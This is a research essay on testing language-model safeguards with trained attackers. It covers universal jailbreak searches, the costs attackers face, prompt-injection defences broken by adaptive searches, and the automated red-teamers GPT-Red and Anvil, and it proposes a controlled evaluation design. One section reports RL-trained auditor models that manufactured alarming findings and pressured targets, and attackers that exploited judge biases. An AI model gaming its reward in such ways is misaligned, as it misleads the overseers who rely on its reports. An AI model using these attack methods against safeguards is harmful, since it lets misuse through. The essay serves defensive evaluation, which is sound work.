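Part of the improvement may have come from learning to write coherent prompts. Before training, the Munich attacker sometimes produced empty or incoherent prompts, and Limbach and colleagues suspect that its first training cycle partly taught it to write coherently. Another part could have come from attackers learning not to censor themselves. Microsoft's untrained Qwen 3.5 9B attacker scored close to zero because it recognized the task as adversarial and censored itself, but it stopped doing so after about ten training steps. An attacker could improve in both ways without learning anything about how the target refuses.

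As a control for willingness, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that had been trained not to refuse requests but not trained to attack. With one message per request, it succeeded on 22.5% of AdvBench requests and 25.5% of HarmBench requests, no better than the ordinary model. The attacker trained on GPT-4.1's responses scored about 79% on both. For that model, at least, the gain came from learning how to attack, not from becoming more willing to do so.

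Comparison with the untrained baselines does not show whether pooling the feedback was better than using it separately on each request. The Munich attacker learned from 92,160 responses per target. Someone could instead use the same number to train a separate attacker for each test request. If the shared attacker did better than the separate ones, the difference would be due to sharing. If the separate attackers did as well, the shared attacker's advantage over the fresh searches in the table would come from the extra feedback and the method of learning from it.

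Limbach and colleagues trained separate attackers for individual requests only in preliminary runs, to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of prompts to learn from. They did not compare these attackers with the shared one at equal total compute. They say they trained one attacker for all 60 requests to save compute, which is a good practical reason for sharing but not evidence that a shared attacker finds more failures.

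In early experiments at NVIDIA, Padmakumar and colleagues found that an attacker trained on a single goal usually wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited flaws in the scoring than one trained on many goals. However, the single-goal attacker got its reward directly from a garak detector instead of a language model with a scoring guide, so either the narrower training or the different reward could be the cause.

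These studies show that trained attackers can break requests that fresh searches with the same budget per request did not. That is enough for premise 3 if training queries are counted separately. None of the studies isolates the effect of learning across requests, so the trained attackers may have found more for other reasons.

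## Which real attackers reuse what they learn

Training an attacker, or searching for a universal jailbreak, takes a lot of resources before it produces any answers. It is worthwhile only for people who need many answers or can pass the method on. Premise 4, that attackers who matter could use a trained attacker or get the same advantage by other means, therefore depends on what those attackers want from a model as well as on their skill and money.

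### One answer, a long project or a shared method

A user who wants one forbidden answer gains little from learning across requests, because a fresh search on that request may be enough. A per-prompt test therefore represents this user well. Fresh searches sometimes succeed even on well-defended models. Franco (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models with several automated searches in which an attacking model refines its own attempts. The strongest search succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and at most 6.1% of those to Claude Fable 5. The attacking model needed only one or two refinement steps and no help from a human expert.

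Other harmful projects need many answers. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, and that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. A third kind of attacker finds a method once and shares it with people who may lack the skill to find one themselves.

Suppose that on one system every answer needs its own search, which costs $20. On another, a single method works on every request. The first answer costs $500, including finding the method, and each later answer costs $1.

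| Attacker | Answers | Separate searches | One method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one question | 1 | $20 | $500 |
| Person with a long project | 200 | $4,000 | $699 |
| 100 people sharing a method | 5,000 | $100,000 | $5,499 |

The first answer costs 25 times as much to get from the second system, but that system costs less to attack in total from the 27th answer on. Doubling the cost of its first answer would add $500 to each total, while raising the cost of each further answer from $1 to $20 would add $3,781 to the long project and almost $95,000 to the shared one. The 99 people who receive the shared method pay only $50 each for their 50 answers, so the cost of finding it does not deter them.

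OpenAI goes further, arguing that if every turn of a cyberattack needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. That is true only if a failure forces the attacker to start again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten turns take an average of 20 attempts when the attacker can retry a failed turn, and 2,046 when every failure sends them back to the first turn. A developer can move attackers towards having to start again by ending the conversation or suspending the account after a failed attempt.

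A single answer can still be dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating if one output is severe enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. It may be a fixed text or a procedure for disguising any request. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it in *State of Jailbreaks* as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information.

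Testers look for universal jailbreaks because they make long projects and sharing easier for attackers. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for both. It scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester keeps confidential, scores zero for ease of discovery. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for ease of discovery, so publishing one can raise its severity.

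A universal jailbreak also has to leave the model useful. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected its abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further changes to the safeguards it succeeded on none. That final result applies only to this jailbreak, and OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

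### How long experts need

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

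The two times measure different work, however. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore comes from losing a ready-made method. That loss matters a great deal for attackers who rely on sharing, but the ratio does not show how much harder it became to find a new attack.

Progress also varied by topic and company. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The time needed to break the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

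Newer results show no further jump of that size. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to turn up similar ones. These results are for cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biological comparison. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate for the company's next model, not how long experts took to jailbreak it. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

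Outsiders would probably need longer than AISI did. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some enforcement so AISI could examine parts of the system separately. But a determined group can work for months and start from what others have published.

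### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, is the most systematic public count of universal jailbreaks. It covers 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team assembled 67 static techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 are core strategies for presenting a request, while others strengthen the attack, transform its text or follow up on the first response.

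The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. The red-teamer had to use each core strategy equally often but could choose what to combine it with, and favoured techniques that tend to work in practice. These choices were a prior in the same sense as a trained attacker's, but they came from a person's experience.

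Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
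|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

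The dollar figures are for an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests, drops it if it does badly, and tests the remaining ones on about 100 requests until one passes. For Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak in a single domain costs between $102 and $206 with this screening and between $719 and $954 without it. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak. They cover payments to the model's provider by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

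FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost at least $14,200 in any one domain, if one exists. Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations puts the upper limit on the share that are universal jailbreaks at about 0.3%, by the rule of three. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would still allow some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. AISI's success against GPT-5.6 before its release shows why it matters that a failed random search doesn't rule out jailbreaks, although OpenAI had worked to fix the ones AISI reported by launch.

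The judge probably made the counts too low. In a check against human labels, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biological attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strong filters are another likely reason. When biological requests were sent without a jailbreak, Grok's provider blocked more than 80% of them before the model could respond, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%.

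### Whether a better prior changes the rankings

If a better prior made every target look weaker but left their order unchanged, a low-effort test with random attacks would be enough to compare them. FAR.AI's results partly support this. For the two weaker models, the team compared average success rates under random and expert-guided attacks across all ten combinations of model and domain. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones.

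The test's design limits that conclusion. Both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so the expert could not invent a new kind of attack. The expert also did not tailor the combinations to any model or domain. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models, so we can't tell from this result which of the two is more robust.

The results differ in the held-out tests by Limbach and colleagues, where each attacker trained on the target it would face. Across their eight targets, the rank correlation between the best fresh search's success rates and the trained attacker's is 0.79. The three targets without added defences were the easiest to break for both, and in the same order. Among the five with added defences, the correlation is only 0.10. For example, the Llama model with circuit breakers tied for second most robust of the five against fresh searches but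 was the least robust against the trained attacker.

That second correlation is very uncertain because it is based on five targets and 40 requests, and the success rates also depend on the judge. Still, the two studies are compatible, since a better prior may change the order among strong systems without closing the gap between them and weak ones. If so, a developer choosing between two good defences would need the more capable attacker, while a buyer who only wants to avoid the weakest models could probably rely on a simpler test.

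### Suspensions, monitoring and substitute models

Researchers can usually query a target as often as their budget allows, but real attackers can lose access. OpenAI may review, restrict, or ban accounts that show signs of misuse. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

These measures affect the search for a method much more than its later use. Training the attacker in Limbach and colleagues' experiment required 92,160 responses from each target. If monitoring flagged 1% of them and the developer suspended an account after ten flags, training would use up about 92 accounts per target. Someone who then used the trained attacker to get 200 answers would receive about two flags at the same rate. The real gap may be wider, because a search consists largely of failed attempts,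 while a working jailbreak has already got past the checks that block a response.

AISI's red team also needs many prompts to find a jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team's algorithm sending thousands of automated prompts to one model before the model complied. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because this kind of optimization triggers many flags, AISI advises developers to monitor across interactions as well as within each one.

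Like a per-prompt test, a monitor that judges each exchange separately cannot connect a long series of similar attempts. OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations. It also gives accounts it considers higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, which makes the pattern harder to see, but the search then takes more resources.

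Attackers can avoid the developer's monitoring by training against an open-weight model on their own computers. But attacks transfer poorly between targets of very different robustness, and an open-weight model lacks a commercial system's private filters. An attacker could build imitations of those filters, but would have to guess how they work and would still need some queries to the real system.

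For many purposes, a person with an open-weight model would not need to attack a commercial one. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for its tests and to produce the answers its scoring guides were based on. It also warns that people blocked by one model can look for another that will help them. Anthropic's scale reflects this by giving its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has. A trained attacker is therefore most useful against models that are better defended and more capable than the alternatives.

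Few people could train a meta-learned attacker directly against such a system without being noticed. The groups most able to do so have many accounts, a good substitute model, or enough money to keep replacing what they lose. FAR.AI cites reports of lone attackers, terrorist groups and states misusing AI models, but none of those reports describes them training a meta-learned attacker. Premise 4 also allows for people getting the same advantage by other means, and the evidence for this is stronger. A universal jailbreak lets people benefit from a search they could not have carried out themselves, and they can keep using it until the developer finds and blocks it.

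## Whether evaluations should include trained attackers

A buyer may run robustness tests to rank several products, while a developer preparing a release needs to know whether a determined attacker could get past the safeguards. A trained attacker is more obviously useful to the developer, because the buyer mainly needs comparable scores that are cheap to produce.

### Attacks fitted to each defence

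Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences provide the clearest evidence that weak attackers give misleading scores. Each of their attacks repeats four steps: it proposes candidate prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising candidates and updates how it proposes new ones. The reinforcement learning version updates a language model's weights. The search version keeps a database of earlier attempts and uses a language model to improve on them. For each defence, the team picked the attacks it thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

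Only two of the 12 defences were tested on refusals; the other ten were meant to stop prompt injection. One of the two was circuit breakers, which Limbach and colleagues also tested. The other was RPO, whose designers optimized text against known attacks and added it to the model's instructions. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and 98% against RPO.

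The human competition also covered only prompt injection. Participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could see the AI agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

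These results support testing each defence with an attack fitted to it. This differs from training an attacker across refusal cases, because an expert can study one defence and write an attack for it without having worked on any other request. Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, as tests of MELON show. MELON defends against prompt injection by running the model a second time without the user's original request and checking whether it takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

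The reinforcement learning attacker learned from many attempts, but the team aimed to break each defence and did not measure how much practice on one request helped with another. Held-out tests like the one by Limbach and colleagues measure this. Each of their attackers had the advantage of training on many requests and on the defended system it would later face.

### A standard attacker for everyone

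Research on image classifiers had a similar problem a few years earlier. Researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attack and its settings, and a badly tuned attack made the defence look strong. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. One of the four is the Square attack, the search with coloured squares. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. All but one were less accurate under attack than their designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

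AutoAttack gave researchers a minimum strength of attack and a common basis for comparison. A standard trained attacker could do the same for tests of refusals. If every system faced the same attacker with the same budget and judge, a developer could no longer get a good score by choosing a weak attack.

A system can pass a standard test and still be easy to break. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 published defences for image classifiers, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that nobody can automate adapting an attack to a defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, therefore also invites results from adaptive attacks, partly to keep new defences from being fitted to AutoAttack alone.

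Automation has improved since then, because language models can now read a description of a defence and propose ways around it. Testers could also standardize the training procedure instead of the finished attacker, then train a new attacker on each system. That would adapt the attack without anyone redesigning it, but it would take much more compute, because every system would need its own training run. A fixed procedure could also miss weaknesses that an expert would notice.

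The AutoAttack precedent applies less well to refusals. AutoAttack starts a new search on every image, so its success shows the value of a strong common standard but is not evidence for the value of learning across cases. A successful attack is also easier to define for images, because the attacker may change a picture only by a set amount and the classifier's label either becomes wrong or stays right. A test of refusals needs a judge, whose errors can affect the ranking.

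### GPT-Red and Anvil

OpenAI and Anthropic already use automated attackers, called GPT-Red and Anvil respectively. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, with the attacker and the defending models learning at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures, such as successful prompt injections, and the defenders for resisting the attacks and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training on text.

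OpenAI tested GPT-Red on prompt injection scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In another test, it made a coding agent leak private data in more of the ten held-out scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack, and it used fewer tokens. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red achieved all three of its malicious goals on the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order. These results are good evidence that a trained attacker can handle new situations, although none of them involves a refusal.

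Anvil looks for jailbreaks by running many independent Claude agents in parallel, each adjusting its requests to the target's replies, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account of Anthropic's announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Researchers can supply starting strategies, but the system relies mainly on Claude's reasoning and ability to work as an agent. It is therefore closer to a very capable attacker starting a fresh search than to one trained on refusal cases.

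Anthropic built the system to replace bug bounties, a slower kind of test in which a company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In one bounty on Anthropic's biological safeguards, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of outperforming the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme, and its *Previous goals* gives October 6 as the date it met that goal. Anthropic reports that, across the same eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

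In a cybersecurity test with 24 combinations of task and target, outside experts tried 22 and reported success on 11. Anthropic found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the attack code, which broke the rule that the protected target must do all the work. Anvil succeeded on all 24 under that rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on each. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it.

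With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best automated system. Some of this advantage comes from Anvil's tools, which let it probe the scores that the safeguards gave to each request. The previous system could not do this, and an outside attacker would not normally see the scores either, so Anvil may find jailbreaks faster than an equally skilled outsider could. Anvil is therefore better at finding weaknesses for Anthropic to fix than at estimating how long a real attacker would take.

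### When the same attacker trains and tests a model

After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red and reported that the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test environments were new to the model, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The result therefore shows that the model learned to resist GPT-Red, and is weaker evidence of how it would do against an attacker that uses different methods.

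OpenAI has other evidence of improvement. On its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests or losing general ability. A more demanding test would be to train GPT-Red again, this time against GPT-5.6, and measure how much of its earlier success it regained.

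Anthropic's approach comes closer to that because Anvil adapts to its target. The company used Anvil to evaluate and improve safeguards against users extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, then ran it against the new versions. Anthropic also replayed a fixed set of attacks and measured how often real users' extraction attempts succeeded. The table shows 智东西's figures for earlier and later versions.

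| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the safeguards missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The rows for Anvil give the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. On the fixed attacks alone, the safeguards appeared to have almost solved the problem, but an adaptive attacker still got through with a little over three times as many requests. The figures for real traffic are especially useful because neither Anvil nor Anthropic chose those attacks. But Anthropic made other improvements during the same period, so the drop cannot be attributed to Anvil alone.

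Optimizing a model against one measure can also make it worse in ways the measure barely reflects. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an AI agent to restore refusals to a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed them. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, and the researchers kept 337 others for a final test. In that test, judgments of harmful assistance fell from 470 out of 663 to one, compared with 26 for Google's official release.

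The restored model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, or about 7%, up from none. This exceeded the five-point limit that Skye and Eam had set in advance, but the model's combined score was still well above the official release's. They argue that evaluations should differ from the techniques used in training. For a model hardened with one trained attacker, that means testing it with a different attacker.

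### Comparable scores and cheap proxies

A fixed set of attacks gives every system the same prompts, which is one reason for MLCommons to use known attacks. A trained attacker writes different prompts for different targets, and two training runs on the same target may produce attackers of different strength. Anvil also usually breaks more targets when a stronger Claude model runs it, so a system could get a worse score next year without having changed.

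Quick tests may also rank systems well enough. FAR.AI found that an expert's attacks and random attacks ranked weaker models in nearly the same order. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examines whether quick tests can predict how a model would do against a set of attackers that needs much more compute. The tests included sending harmful requests directly, starting the model's answer for it, and using gradients to alter the numbers that represent the input text inside the model.

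Direct requests did not often succeed, but they and the gradient attacks predicted the success rates of the full set of attackers with a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97. They needed about a thousandth of the computation. A buyer who only wants to know which model is more robust could save a lot of money by using them.

However, a test that takes few resources can only rank systems that it sometimes breaks. Nasr and colleagues published results for several defences against prompt injection, each with different models. The table shows the success rates of a standard static attack and their search attack on two of those models.

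| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On Gemini, the static attack and the search attack rank the eight set-ups in much the same order (rank correlation 0.83). The static attack greatly understates how vulnerable they all are, but it would be a reasonable guide for a buyer choosing between them. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, so all eight set-ups look equally safe, but the search attack succeeded on 47% to 81% of the tests.

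Fixed attacks also reveal less as models get better at refusing. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) found that attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost always failed, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. The models that are hardest to tell apart using fixed attacks are often those whose failures would matter most.

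Evaluators also have to validate a proxy test by running the more compute-intensive attackers on enough systems to show that the results are similar, then check again when attackers or defences change. Beyer and colleagues' correlations apply to the attackers in their comparison. A trained attacker might rank systems differently, as the results of Limbach and colleagues tentatively suggest for well-defended targets.

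For its tests on hidden reasoning, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. According to 智东西, an evaluation that started from this library took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order. This reuse of earlier search work is a form of amortization. The result suggests that a test can be fairly quick and consistent without giving up adaptive attacks. The library would become less useful if developers trained their safeguards against the same strategies.

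For comparing systems, a trained attacker is more useful alongside a fixed test than in place of one. The fixed test shows whether a system has improved on the same prompts, and adding a trained attacker helps check whether that improvement holds against an opponent that can change its approach.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker that learns from a judge's scores will learn whatever raises them, including ways to fool the judge. Rosu and Wang (2026) saw this happen in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models, which means questioning them over many turns to look for hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditing differs from attacking refusals, but it also rewards one model for finding faults in another.

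Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its results looked, which led to auditors that pressured their targets into confessions. They also tried an all-or-nothing reward, using targets with a hidden behaviour they had planted in the instructions, and this led to aggressive and manipulative questioning. Neither reward worked, because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to describe conclusions they had not established.

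The training worked much better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each alone. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no planted behaviour, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. When half of the training used such targets, the small Haiku model scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It also began to vary scenarios and wording systematically to see how the target's responses changed.

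Attackers on language models show the same tendency. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model produce a chosen phrase, and the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score. This exploited a known bias of language models and revealed little about the defence. The largest lead that Limbach and colleagues recorded for their trained attacker also shrank sharply under a judge not used in training.

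Fixed attacks have an advantage over trained attackers because they cannot learn a judge's weaknesses during a test. But the judge still makes errors on them, and any search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will also tend to select those errors. Rosu and Wang's results suggest that testers can reduce the problem by how they design the attacker's training. A model known to give only harmless answers might serve as the equivalent of a target with nothing planted, since any success reported against it would be a judging error.

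### Releasing the attacker

Outside researchers can't fully check a score without access to the attacker that produced it, but publishing a strong attacker also gives it to people who want to misuse models. For this reason, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys. This protects users of other systems that GPT-Red can break, but readers have to trust OpenAI's figure of 0.05%.

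The danger depends on where the attacker's ability is stored. Someone who obtained the weights of a trained attacker would have most of what they needed to use it. Anvil's ability comes mainly from Claude, which has safeguards. When Anthropic left these safeguards on in the attacking model, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anvil's code would therefore be of limited use with the public version of Claude. Someone could run similar code on an open-weight model without such safeguards, but a less capable model would probably find fewer jailbreaks.

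Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on deploying defences that only appear robust. This is a good argument for publishing how an attack works, so that others can test their own defences, but it is less convincing for releasing a trained attacker that already works on systems in use, especially if the developers of those systems have not had time to fix the weaknesses. Rosu and Wang published the code for training their auditors.

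Independent testing does not require a public release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several early versions of its safeguards. Their testers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. A similar body could keep its own trained attacker, use it on several companies' systems and publish the scores. Readers would still have to trust the tester, but it would not be evaluating its own product.

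### When a trained attacker finds nothing

A strong attacker's failure is better evidence of robustness than a weak one's, but it is not proof. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can, at most, fail to prove that a defence is broken. They add that developers should not treat success against automated attacks as the goal, because a system fitted to those attacks may remain vulnerable to others.

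Automated attackers have often tried too narrow a range of strategies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier ones that tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. Anvil has a wider range but still missed some strategies that people found. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks on its biological safeguards into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human attacks, and six only in Anvil's.

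Anvil's average score was higher than the human testers' on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used. Replacing human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the known strategies, most of them apparently weaker. A weak strategy can still matter, because a later attacker may carry it out better or combine it with another.

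## How to run and report a test with a trained attacker

None of the published comparisons separates the benefit of sharing lessons across refusal cases from the benefit of getting more feedback from the target. A test could separate the two by running several attackers on the same held-out cases and controlling the resources each one uses. The six-way comparison proposed below takes most of its parts from published tests, but no study covered so far has combined them.

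### Six attackers on the same cases

| Attacker | What it does on each held-out case | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Repeats the request unaltered | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Static attacks | Sends rewritings prepared in advance | Maple and colleagues |
| Fresh search | Starts a new search | Limbach and colleagues |
| Separate attackers | Trains a new copy of the attacker on that case alone | Limbach and colleagues, in preliminary runs |
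| Shared attacker | Writes prompts with weights trained on other cases, then frozen | Limbach and colleagues |
| Adapted attacker | Starts from the shared attacker's weights and trains further on that case | Proposal, based on the idea behind MAML |

The plain request should get as many attempts as the other attackers, because repetition alone can be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate by repeating unaltered requests 50 times. They note that this is close to the 88% achieved by the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model, where most of the other methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

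Comparing the separate attackers with the shared attacker isolates the value of sharing, provided both approaches use the same total number of responses from the target. Suppose there are 60 training cases and 100 held-out cases, and the testers allow 100,000 responses for training. Each separate attacker uses 1,000 responses to train on its own held-out case, while the shared attacker uses all 100,000 on the training cases. Learning then stops, and each held-out case receives 100 scored attempts from its separate attacker and 100 from the shared attacker, so each approach uses 110,000 responses in total. The starting model, learning method and judge are the same, so the only difference is which cases the attackers practised on.

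This is a hard test for the shared attacker, because each separate attacker has practised on the case it is tested on. If the shared attacker still breaks more cases, learning from other requests helped more than the same amount of practice on the request itself.

The adapted attacker gets the shared attacker's training and then another 1,000 responses on each held-out case. It has the same practice on the case as a separate attacker and differs only in its starting weights. Any lead over the separate attacker therefore measures the benefit of the learned starting weights when training is counted separately, as in premise 1. The adapted attacker uses 210,000 responses in total, so the comparison is unequal when all training is counted.

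The testers should run the fresh search for 100 responses per case, as in an ordinary per-prompt test, and then continue it to 1,100. The longer run shows how much a search could gain from the extra feedback without any training. For each attacker, only the last 100 responses per case count towards the success rate, so all attackers have the same number of scored attempts.

Limbach and colleagues had nearly everything needed for this experiment. Their settings for a separate attacker use six cycles of 512 responses, or 3,072 per case. On their 40 held-out cases, that would total 122,880 responses, compared with 92,160 for the shared attacker. Cutting each cycle to 384 responses would make the totals equal.

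The target and the attacker both need to stay fixed during the test. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defending model that was learning at the same time, but measured the attacker's success against an unchanged copy of the defender. Otherwise, improvements in the defence could have hidden the attacker's progress. Testers also need to reset the attacker's memory after each held-out case. OpenAI let GPT-Red carry lessons between ten held-out scenarios and choose which to try next. This is realistic, but a shared attacker that did this would no longer be frozen, and its score would depend on the order of the cases.

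### Splitting the cases

A random split, like the one Limbach and colleagues used, tests an attacker on new requests of familiar kinds. It gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm, where an attacker may do much worse, as Padmakumar and colleagues found with unseen goals.

The proposed test therefore uses both kinds of split. With ten harm categories, the testers would set aside two and randomly divide the examples in the other eight between training and testing. Doing this five times, with a different pair set aside each time, would leave out every category once. The report should give the results for familiar and new categories separately, because an average would hide an attacker that does well on the former and fails on the latter. Five training runs take a lot more computing than one, so a smaller test might leave out only one pair, chosen before training starts.

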